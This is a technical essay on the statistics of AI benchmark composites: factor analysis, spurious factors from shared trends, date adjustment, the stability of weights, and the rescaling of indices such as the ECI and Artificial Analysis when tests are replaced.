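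A regression that uses all the factor scores together loses nothing, because it can add back what the formula subtracted. This is why the first factor can be nearly useless alone while the three together predict better than the plain mean. A factor extracted on its own, without rotation, would be close to a weighted average of the benchmarks and would probably predict about as well as the mean. The figure of 0.950 therefore shows that an analyst who wants one number shouldn't simply take the first factor from a rotated solution, but it isn't evidence against single composites.

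The same scoring formula probably also explains why Zhu's results differed across the four prediction methods tried. With ridge regression and elastic net, a similar penalised regression, the three factors did better than the plain mean on every economic target. With random forests and gradient boosting, the plain mean did better on every target, and using the three factors instead raised the mean squared error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively.

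Both of the latter methods are built from decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, each on one input. When the input is the mean score, a few splits are enough to sort models from weak to strong. When the inputs are three factor scores with their common part removed, general capability appears only in a weighted sum of all three. A tree needs many splits to approximate that sum, and about 77 training configurations are too few to support them. Giving the trees the mean score plus two measures of specialisation would show whether this is the reason.

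For now the linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate even when they used only the mean (0.49 and 0.53, against 0.47 for ridge regression). But the analysis plan didn't name a method, so Zhu's main comparison depends on a method he chose later.

### Adjusting for release date and model size

A single factor might dominate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu therefore regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. In the three-factor solution, the first factor's share of common variance (the variance that benchmarks share with one another) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

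Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks failed the structural test. In the three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did Terminal-Bench Hard and a test of broad knowledge, which makes "economic" a doubtful name for that factor.

Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size. For each of his 19 subtasks, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, then computed the correlations between the subtasks' residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between subtasks, but most of it remains. Parallel analysis kept six factors after the adjustment, up from five.

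He also makes the stronger claim that the general factor is an illusion created by size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In his preferred model, which includes size as a cause of the abilities and converts scores to logits, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%, so the dominant factor had apparently disappeared.

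But Kearns also fitted a version with logits and without size, in which the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The change of scale alone broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference. Size also still accounts for 38% to 55% of the variation in the three largest factors of his preferred model. Zhu originally attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to size and used it to set his own threshold of a 15-point drop. He later corrected this interpretation but kept the threshold.

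Kearns's predictive test is also less favourable to his model than the averages suggest. For each subtask, he fitted a formula to the weakest 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. His mean squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' principal-component method. His model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, a split that would often arise by chance, and the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A single subtask, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the gap in average error.

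Size alone gave a far larger error than either, at 3.561. As in the tests by Ruan and colleagues, the principal components contain much information that the parameter count lacks, even though size inflates the agreement between subtasks.

### Differences that one score hides

The pattern favouring Claude models described earlier, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", is the second principal component of the ECI's data. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It converted scores to logits and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models before running PCA.

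The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even, as expected of a measure of general capability. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and long agentic tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on a video test (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, and GPT-5 had the lowest score.

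The second component was only borderline in parallel analysis, and the method of filling gaps may have inflated it. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so filling a gap with their scores would strengthen any pattern the family already shows. The threshold for keeping a component was too low unless the random tables used for comparison had the same gaps filled in the same way.

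Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method, which did not fill any gaps in the data. They compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its single capability estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence of specialisation, but it supports the earlier finding. Two models with equal ECI scores may therefore differ noticeably on agentic work or tasks with images, and knowing who made them helps predict which will do better.

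A single score leaves out much more when it is used to compare models with people. People find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy, but most score near chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single ranking cannot reproduce both results because it would put the same side ahead on both tests.

A four-axis version of the ECI, published in 2026 by researchers outside Epoch AI, addresses this by giving each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, a₁ to a₄, which determine how much each ability counts. The expected score is

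c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-curve as before. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on them:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
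|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | Probably above the average person, below human experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology knowledge | Probably above every human group in the data |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
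| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | Unclear, because nobody has run most of these tests on recent models |

A single score would combine these results into one position relative to people, and that position would depend mostly on which tests the index included. Tests like GPQA Diamond, in the second row, reward breadth of recall. The best model scores 95% on it, compared with a human specialist baseline of 81%, but this doesn't mean the model would be the better scientist.

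The four axes are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 6% of the score table was filled, and repeated runs of the fit found different axes when no further assumptions were made. To stabilize the results, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best AI models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

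The four-axis version predicted hidden scores much better than a one-axis version of the same model. This supports using more than one axis, but the table included people as well as AI models. Since a single axis clearly fails for people, some of the improvement may not reflect differences among AI models. The researchers could check this by repeating the comparison on the AI models' scores alone.

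All of these analyses can find only dimensions that the benchmarks cover, so a one-factor result applies only to the tests included. Ten text-based benchmarks could correlate perfectly without measuring vision. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found one factor in ten common benchmarks, then tested up to ten models on visual pattern puzzles based on a standard human intelligence test. Puzzle scores had a correlation of just 0.09 with the models' average on the common benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this doesn't prove that the puzzles measure a separate ability.

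### Does a composite predict better than its parts?

A composite that misses some detail may still be the best available predictor of something important. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability score could predict METR's time horizons. They chose about 60% of the models that METR had measured, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested the line on the remaining 40%. The result was

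time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on their original scale. The gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a 48-fold increase in the time horizon. Errors grow in the same way, so a model whose capability is overestimated by 0.1 will have a predicted time horizon about 45% too long.

On the test models, the prediction had an R² of 0.85. The researchers then made the same prediction from individual benchmarks. They excluded 20 of their 38 benchmarks because those had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Among the other 18, the median R² was 0.62, and some, including SWE-bench Verified, had a negative R², meaning they predicted worse than guessing the average.

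The composite's apparent win comes from an uneven comparison. The composite had roughly 26 models, while the six benchmarks that beat it had at most 13 each. FrontierMath reached an R² of 0.97 with about ten models, which leaves only four for the test. With so few test models, R² can easily be very high or below zero by chance. The researchers make this point about FrontierMath, but it applies equally to benchmarks that did badly.

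The range of models matters as well. R² compares the prediction errors with the spread of the values to be predicted:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the log time horizons)

For the composite, prediction errors make up 15% of the variance. If a single benchmark predicted just as accurately but its models covered a narrower range, with a standard deviation 63% as large, the variance would be only 40% as large and R² would fall to 1 − 0.15/0.40, or about 0.62. So the whole gap between the composite and the typical benchmark could arise even if both predicted equally well. Ho and colleagues don't report the range for each benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from this difference in range.

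GPQA Diamond is a somewhat better comparison because Epoch AI runs it on many models. Its R² was 0.75, not far below the composite's. The fairest test would use the same models for every predictor, repeat the random split many times, and include release date as a predictor. Time horizons have grown steadily for years, so any quantity that rises over time would predict them fairly well.

However, the composite could make a prediction for about twice as many models as any of the six benchmarks that had a higher R², and it will still make predictions after individual tests are saturated. For an analyst who needs an estimate for a newly released model, this coverage may matter more than a few points of R².

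The more demanding test is to publish a prediction before the measurement exists. Anthropic gave analysts an opportunity in 2026, when it began to include an internal version of the ECI in the documents that accompany its models. The internal index uses Epoch AI's method but adds benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't publish. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI read the values off Anthropic's chart and fitted a line to earlier models' time horizons. The line had an R² above 0.99 for the 50% time horizon and gave these predictions:

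| Model | Predicted time horizon at 50% success | Predicted time horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The R² above 0.99 measures only how well the line fits the models used to draw it. Those models all come from one developer, and each is generally more capable than the last, so a close fit is easier to get than it would be across the whole industry. The two predictions also extend the line beyond the models it was fitted to.

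Anthropic's chart in the Mythos Preview document mistakenly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, instead of the original June version that Epoch AI uses as its anchor. The two versions are about 4 ECI points apart on Ho and colleagues' capability estimates. The error doesn't affect predictions from a line fitted within that chart, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves them unchanged, but it would distort a comparison with Epoch AI's published scores. Anthropic corrected the anchor in the document for Opus 4.7.

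METR's measurement neither confirms nor refutes the prediction for Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR added an early version of the model to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A true value of 40 hours would fit that result, but so would 20 or 100. The consultant had anticipated this problem, noting that METR's longest task takes 30 hours and that very few take more than 16.

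The 80% predictions of 2.6 and 5.5 hours are easier to test, because METR has plenty of tasks of about those lengths. If METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview were close to 5.5 hours, that would be good evidence that the index can forecast performance on long tasks one model ahead. A figure of 2 hours would suggest that the index had risen for reasons that don't improve performance on such tasks, perhaps because the unpublished benchmarks measure something else.

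## Separating a common ability from a shared trend

Almost every AI benchmark score has risen for years. Any two quantities that both rise will correlate, whether or not they have a common cause. For example, cinema ticket prices and the number of satellites in orbit have both gone up for decades, though neither affects the other. A large first component in a table of benchmark scores could therefore mean that the tests measure a common ability, or only that the scores all rose over the same period. Economists have studied this problem closely because output, prices and wages also drift over time.

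### How unrelated series come to look related

The simplest model of a drifting quantity is a random walk, in which each month's value is last month's value plus a random step:

y_t = y_{t−1} + ε_t

The steps of a random walk are independent, but each has a permanent effect. If monthly steps have a standard deviation of 1, the walk will typically be about 10 units from its starting point after 100 months. The walk is non-stationary because its variance keeps growing.

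Two unrelated random walks typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, and more months of data don't bring it closer to zero. By comparison, two series of 100 independent random numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.1. If both walks also rise by 0.3 a month, their correlation over 100 months will be about 0.8, because the rise contributes about 75 to the variance of each walk and the random steps contribute about 17.

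Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed what happens when an analyst applies PCA to many such series. A few components absorb nearly all the variation, even when no series has anything to do with any other. Their later paper, *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024), restates the exact result for random walks. With many series and many dates, component k explains a share of the variance equal to

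6 / (kπ)²

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%. These shares are large because a random walk moves mostly in slow swings. After subtracting its mean, we can split the walk into cosine waves, the first of which completes half a cycle over the whole period, the second a full cycle, and so on. On average, wave k contributes variance in proportion to 1/(kπ)². These terms add up to 1/6, so wave k's share of the variance is 6/(kπ)². All the walks consist mainly of the same few slow waves, in different amounts and with different signs, so the leading components reproduce the waves.

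These shapes could easily mislead someone studying AI progress. The first spurious component is half a cosine cycle, which looks like steady improvement because it runs smoothly from one extreme to the other. The second is U-shaped, and an analyst might mistake it for a change of era. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows the same waves in a simulated random walk of 1,000 steps through 10,000 dimensions.

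Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated a milder case, with 100 independent series over 100 periods. Half were random walks and half were pure noise. The first three components still explained 38% of the variance:

| Component | Unrelated random walks, in theory | 50 random walks and 50 noise series, simulated | The same 100 series after removing what each one's past predicts |
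|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 22.6% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Total | 82.7% | 38.1% | 11.5% |

The simulated shares are lower than the theoretical ones partly because half the series don't drift. Hamilton and colleagues also standardised every series, which stops the walks that wandered furthest from dominating. But Onatski and Wang prove in the *Supplement to "Spurious Factor Analysis"* (2021) that standardising doesn't remove the problem.

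In simulated data with no common factors, a standard rule for choosing the number of factors selected at least two in every sample. It selected three or more in 33% of samples with 100 time periods and in 99% of samples with 1,000, so the error got worse with more data.

This can also happen with series that aren't pure random walks. Onatski and Wang consider series that drift but are slowly pulled back towards a fixed mean, and in one example the first component still explained well over a third of the variance. They also recount that in 2009 the economist Harald Uhlig replaced 245 real economic series with unrelated artificial ones that were about equally persistent. The components explained such a similar share of the variance that he first suspected an error in his code.

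PCA can also find a real common trend in raw data. When Hamilton and colleagues tied half of their series to one shared random walk, the first component explained 46% of the variance and the second only 3%, and the rule correctly found one factor. This sharp drop differs from the gradual decline in the table. But a sharp drop doesn't show that the factor is real when every series trends steadily upward, because unrelated series would then also produce one very large component.

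### Why a table of models is not a time series

An economic series measures the same thing repeatedly, such as the US unemployment rate each month, and each value depends heavily on the previous one. A score table has a different AI model in every row, and sorting the rows by release date doesn't create that kind of dependence. A small model released a week after a large one may score 30 points lower, and that drop won't affect the next large model's score. PCA also ignores the order of the rows.

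Improvements do accumulate to some extent, because a successful training method usually carries over to later models. The record score on a benchmark and the scores of successive versions from one developer therefore behave more like an economic series than the full list of scores does.

The formula for random walks also assumes many series. In Onatski and Wang's simulations of persistent series, the first component's share typically missed its theoretical value by about a fifth with only 20 series and 20 dates. Few AI score tables have even 20 complete columns. An analyst therefore can't subtract 61% from the first component's share and treat the rest as real.

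A table of models has one advantage over economic data. Economists can observe only one US economy each month, but a table of models usually includes strong and weak models released at about the same time. An analyst can therefore check whether models that are better at mathematics than their contemporaries are also better at coding.

### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous period, y_t − y_{t−1}. For a random walk, this leaves only the latest step, and the steps of unrelated walks are unrelated. Differencing requires repeated measurements of the same quantity at regular intervals, so in AI it suits a monthly series of record scores better than a table of models.

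Differencing discards the level of each series and turns steady progress into a constant. If two benchmarks each gain exactly 2 points every month, their changes never vary, so no correlation between them can be computed. Differencing also magnifies measurement error. Suppose the true scores on two benchmarks move together perfectly, with monthly changes that have a standard deviation of 2 points, but each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each measured change then contains two errors, which add a variance of 18 to the true variance of 4. The correlation between the measured changes is 4/22, or 0.18.

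Hamilton and colleagues also object to economists' usual rule of differencing a series if it is a random walk and leaving it alone if it tends to return to a mean. A series that retains 99% of its deviation from the mean each month looks almost the same as a random walk over any short period. Yet economists following the rule would enter the first as a level and the second as a change, and these behave so differently that a common component could hardly summarise both.

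Differencing is still useful as a check. Onatski and Wang recommend always comparing the components of the levels with those of the differences. The blog post *Beware of Spurious Factors* describes a less formal check from the same work, which is to plot each component over time beside a known spurious one and be suspicious if they look alike.

### Date adjustment

Date adjustment, which Zhu applied to his table, needs only each model's release date. The analyst fits a trend line to the scores by release date, subtracts it from each score, and runs PCA on the remainders. The result describes how models differ from others of the same age, which is informative only if the table contains models of varied quality from similar dates.

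The adjustment removes everything that the date predicts, including real progress in a common ability. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r, and the date predicts a share d of the variance in each. After adjustment, their correlation is

(r − d) / (1 − d)

If r is 0.88 and d is 0.60, the adjusted correlation is 0.70. The correlation falls even if a single ability explains all of it and all of that ability's growth was real, because the adjustment removes the evidence that came from the ability raising every benchmark's scores as it grew. The result would be the same if separate abilities had merely improved in parallel. Date adjustment can therefore show that the benchmarks share something besides a trend, but not what caused the trend.

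A composite of date-adjusted scores is also useless for measuring progress, because the adjustment sets its trend to zero. To track progress, an analyst could estimate the weights from the adjusted scores and apply them to the original ones. Economists have a similar method, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to Barigozzi and colleagues. It estimates loadings from differenced data and applies them to the levels after removing a time trend.

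The shape of the fitted trend also matters, because scores on many benchmarks follow an S-curve over time. If an analyst fits straight lines to several such benchmarks, models from the same part of the curve will be above the line on all of them or below it on all of them. These shared deviations look like a common factor. Converting percentages to logits before fitting should reduce the problem.

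### Principal components of forecast errors

Hamilton and colleagues propose a method that treats every series the same way. For each one, they run a regression that forecasts its value h periods ahead from its p most recent values:

y_t = k + α₁y_{t−h} + α₂y_{t−h−1} + … + α_p y_{t−h−p+1} + c_t

They then apply PCA to the forecast errors, c_t. The regression adapts to each series, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether the series is a random walk, trends steadily or returns to a mean. For monthly data they suggest forecasting two years ahead (h = 24) from 12 values, because recessions and recoveries are the main cause of errors in such forecasts. On a large set of US economic indicators, the first component of these errors clearly summarized past business cycles.

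However, the method needs a lot of data. Successive two-year forecast errors share 23 of their 24 months, so they drift and can produce spurious factors themselves. With 100 months of the simulated series described earlier, the selection rule wrongly found at least one factor in 99% of samples. It gave the right answer in 79% of samples with 600 months and in every sample with 800. When forecasting one month ahead, 100 months were enough to get the right answer in every sample, but one-month errors are more sensitive to outliers.

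AI benchmarks don't last long enough for the two-year version. Four years of monthly scores give 48 values, but the first 35 lack the history needed to forecast them. That leaves 13 values for a regression with 13 coefficients, so it fits perfectly and leaves no errors to analyse. Even with enough data, the component would exclude any progress that past scores predicted, so it would measure whether benchmarks depart from their expected paths together rather than how capable models are.

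| Method | Data it needs | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Differencing | The same quantity measured at regular intervals, with small errors | Levels and steady gains |
| Date adjustment | Release dates, and models of varied quality at similar dates | Everything the date predicts, including real common progress |
| Components of forecast errors | Long, regular series: about 100 periods for one-period forecasts, and 600 or more months for two-year ones | Everything each series' own past predicts |

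For a table of models, date adjustment is usually the only practical choice of the three.

### Has generality declined?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer used these tools to study whether the common factor in AI benchmarks had weakened. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Most of his analysis uses the 22 models with scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Of these, 19 also have scores on GPQA Diamond.

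He divided the models into four periods and ran PCA on the four benchmarks in each. The last column of this table adds an estimate of the average share that the first component would have if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share | Share expected from unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | about 70% |
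| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | about 45% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | about 50% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | about 60% |

Krakauer concludes that generality rose while developers were all building larger versions of similar models and fell when they began to specialise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period.

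The 64% figure is weak evidence of a common factor, because four models would give about the same share even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, which he says suggests a second factor, though he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. That value is too high, because the four eigenvalues must add up to 4 and the first takes 64% of that, or 2.56, leaving only 1.44 for the rest. His values for the other periods suggest that he multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, so the correct figure is probably 1.41. Even 1.41 is unremarkable, because four models allow only three eigenvalues above zero, and these average 1.33, so the second will often exceed 1 by chance.

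The drop from 92% to 80% is based on more data, but still not enough. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models is compatible with a true value from 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 among seven models is compatible with a true value from −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging six pairs narrows these ranges somewhat, but less than if the pairs were independent, because all six correlations come from the same few models.

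A narrower spread of ability can also lower correlations without any specialisation. If the standard deviation of the common ability shrinks to a fraction s of its former size while the errors stay the same, a correlation of r becomes

rs² / (rs² + 1 − r)

With s = 0.55, a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.73, the value for mid-2024. With s = 0.29, it falls to 0.43, the value for the last period. Some narrowing is likely because average scores on the five-benchmark set rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, and scores close to the maximum leave less room for models to differ.

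The periods also differ in length, with the earlier one lasting 13 months and the later one six. MATH scores in Krakauer's data rose by about 34 points a year, or 37 points over 13 months and 17 over six, so the earlier period contains much more of the shared trend that raises correlations. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain the drop because there is almost no trend within six months, but this doesn't account for the larger trend in the earlier period. Adjusting the scores within each period for date would make the comparison fairer, though seven or eight models are very few for that.

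An analysis of all the models together shows no comparable decline. Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark set in order of release and repeated the PCA each time. The first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He says older models dominate this expanding set and hide the recent decline. That is possible, but the set's wide range of ability and strong trend also keep the share high. He tested the peak for a change in level and obtained p = 0.004, but he warns that successive results share all but one of their models, which the test doesn't allow for.

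His date adjustment gives better evidence about the common factor, though it doesn't show a decline. On the five-benchmark set, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% after he removed a straight-line trend from each benchmark. Krakauer interprets the difference as inflation caused by all models improving together. A single, steadily growing ability would have produced almost the same drop. A share of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.88 between benchmarks. The date predicted between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If we take 60% as typical, the adjusted correlation should be about 0.70 and the first component's share about 76%, close to the observed 77%.

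If these benchmarks had shared only a trend, the first component would have started at about 68% and lost most of that after adjustment, which is very different from the actual result. So they share more than a trend, unless the straight-line fits left behind a good deal of shared curvature.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from removing the first component and correlating what remains. On the five-benchmark set, seven of the ten correlations were then negative, with an average of −0.24, and he suggests that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But removing the first component forces the weighted sum of the leftovers to be zero for every model. If K benchmarks have equal weights and equally large leftovers, the correlations must average

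−1 / (K − 1)

With five benchmarks this is −0.25, so the observed average does not indicate a trade-off between skills. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that each pair shares something besides general capability.

Generality may have declined since early 2024, but these data don't establish it. In Zhu's much larger table from July 2026, the first component still explained 79% of the variance. Zhu used different benchmarks, so his figure can't be compared directly with Krakauer's, but it makes a drop to 64% seem less likely.

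### When the weights change

A first component could keep explaining 90% of the variance while its weights shift from one benchmark to another, and the composite would then measure something different under the same name. To compare two sets of weights, w and w′, both of length 1, an analyst can calculate the angle between them:

cos θ = w₁w′₁ + w₂w′₂ + … + w_Kw′_K

An angle of 0° means the weights are identical. The two sets must cover the same benchmarks, since replacing a benchmark would itself change the weights.

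When Krakauer added DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, to the five-benchmark set, the weights rotated by 6.4°. He calls this his most consequential result and a sign that the meaning of general intelligence had changed, because models had begun to rely on tools for routine work. He also describes the rotation as an order of magnitude larger than any previous step. That is true of the four-benchmark set, where no step exceeded 0.57°, but most earlier steps on the five-benchmark set were between 1° and 3°.

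One unusual model would explain the rotation more simply. Krakauer also removed each of the 19 models in turn and measured how far the weights moved. The average was 1.9°. Removing DeepSeek V3 had the largest effect, at 5.58°, followed by GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.35° and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 3.16°. If reasoning models or tools had caused the rotation, we wouldn't expect GPT-4 to matter so much.

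A method called the jackknife turns these leave-one-out angles into a standard error for the direction of the weights:

√( (n − 1)/n × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_n²) )

The average and the three largest angles imply a standard error of at least 9°, so a rotation of 6.4° is smaller than the uncertainty in the weights. It would also make little practical difference, since starting from equal weights on five benchmarks, it could raise one benchmark's share of the total weight from 20% to about 24%.

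Krakauer mentions a larger change in HumanEval's weight, from about 0.45 to 0.20. The change came from adding a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which left only nine models with complete scores, so it isn't evidence about whether HumanEval became less important over time.

### A stability check

An analyst who wants to know whether a composite's weights have changed can use the following procedure:

1. Fix the list of indicators, and keep only models that have scores on all of them.
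2. Sort the models by release date and divide them into rolling windows with equal numbers of models. Thirty is a reasonable minimum, and even then an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.90.
3. In each window, record the weights, the first component's share and the standard deviation of the scores on every indicator. If the share and the spread fall together, apply the formula for a narrower spread before concluding that models have specialised.
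4. Calculate the angle between the weights of successive windows. Windows that share most of their models will nearly always agree, so also compare windows that don't overlap.
5. Remove each model in turn and recalculate. If the change disappears when one model is left out, report it as a finding about that model.
6. Adjust the scores for date, shuffle the release dates among the models many times and recalculate the angle between non-overlapping windows each time. If the angle from the true dates, using the same adjusted scores, is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.
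7. Apply the weights from each window to the models in the next, and see how much of their variance the composite explains.

The last step guards against components that fit only the data used to find them. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) compared a random walk that moved equally in all directions with one that moved ten times as far in 14 of its 100 dimensions. Ordinary PCA attributed most of the variance in both walks to the first component. Out-of-sample PCA, which tests components on data not used to estimate them, showed that the first walk's variance was spread about evenly and that the 14 dimensions stood out in the second.

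Even a rotation too large to be chance may hardly affect the composite. If every pair of K indicators correlates r and the original weights are equal, the old and new composites have a correlation of

1 / √(1 + q tan² θ), where q = (1 − r) / (1 + (K − 1)r)

| Angle between the weights | Correlation of old and new composites: five benchmarks that correlate 0.88 | The same for ten indicators that correlate 0.16 |
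|---|---|---|
| 6.4° | above 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20° | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| 45° | 0.987 | 0.86 |

A 45° rotation barely changes a composite of strong capability benchmarks, because models that do well on one test do well on the others, but it can reorder many models when the indicators are weak. With weak indicators, it is safer to fix the weights in advance, or to publish scores under both sets of weights and identify the models whose ranks depend on the choice.

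## Keeping the scale comparable when tests are replaced

A composite that runs for years has to replace its tests, because leading models eventually score close to 100% on the old ones. Suppose a publisher averages four tests with equal weights and then swaps one of them for a harder test:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Old fourth test | New fourth test | Old average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
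| Older | 70 | 75 | 80 | 95 | 15 | 80 | 60 |
| Newer | 80 | 80 | 82 | 98 | 50 | 85 | 73 |

The older model's average falls from 80 to 60, although the model hasn't changed. Replacing a test with weight w changes the average by w × (new score − old score), which here is 0.25 × (15 − 95), or −20 points. Someone comparing the older model's original 80 with the newer model's 73 might conclude that AI had got worse, though the newer model scores higher on all five tests.

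Adding 20 points to every new average wouldn't fix this. It would restore the older model to 80 but put the newer one at 93 instead of 85, because the two models' scores are also further apart on the harder test.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Comparisons it preserves | Comparisons it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the test set | Tests saturate and leak | All scores, old and new | Differences among the leading models |
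| Re-run old models on the new set | Computation, and access to old models | All models run on the new set | New scores with those published before the change |
| Link versions through models scored on both | Running a sample of models on both sets | Approximate positions across versions | Small gaps and close rankings |
| Refit the whole history | A statistical model and enough overlapping scores | All models within one edition | Exact values from different editions |

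Freezing takes little work but is effective only for a while. In the example, even a perfect model could score only 2 points higher than the newer model on the old fourth test, which would raise the average by half a point.

Re-running old models on the new tests gives the cleanest comparison, but it can be expensive. Artificial Analysis reports that a task costs an average of $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. At those averages, a 657-task test that the firm added in September 2026 would alone cost about $2,100 for Astra and $5,000 for Fable 5.1. Developers also withdraw models, after which nobody outside the company can re-run them. Very weak models may also all score near 0% on the new tests.

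### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, and the firm sets the weights by hand. Artificial Analysis divides version 5.0.1, from November 2026, into four categories with a quarter of the weight each: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The tests have changed a great deal since August:

| Test | Content | Version 4.1.1 (August) | Version 4.3 (September) | Version 5.0.1 (November) |
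|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional tasks | 20% | 10% | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service | 14% | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business apps | – | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | – | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 16% (v2.1) | 10% (v4.0) | 10% (v4.0) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | 10% | – |
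| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | – | – | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 12% | 10% | 10% (Diamond version) |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% | 10% | 10% (hard subset of v2) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6% | – | – |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6% | 5% | – |
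| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall and avoiding false answers | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage. For AA-Briefcase, the firm instead computes an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, from comparisons between models' work. It converts a rating R to a score of (R − 500)/2000, limited to between 0 and 1. Astra is rated about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives it 4.5 percentage points more on this test and 0.7 more on the index.

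Elo ratings shift as new models join the comparison, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating in its index when it adds the model. This keeps old totals stable, but models added months apart were rated against different opponents. Raschka, who copies the scores into a public gallery, notes that the rating on the website can keep changing after the freeze. The four category scores in his gallery may therefore not average to the official total.

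The change from version 4.1.1 to version 4.3 lowered scores sharply:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
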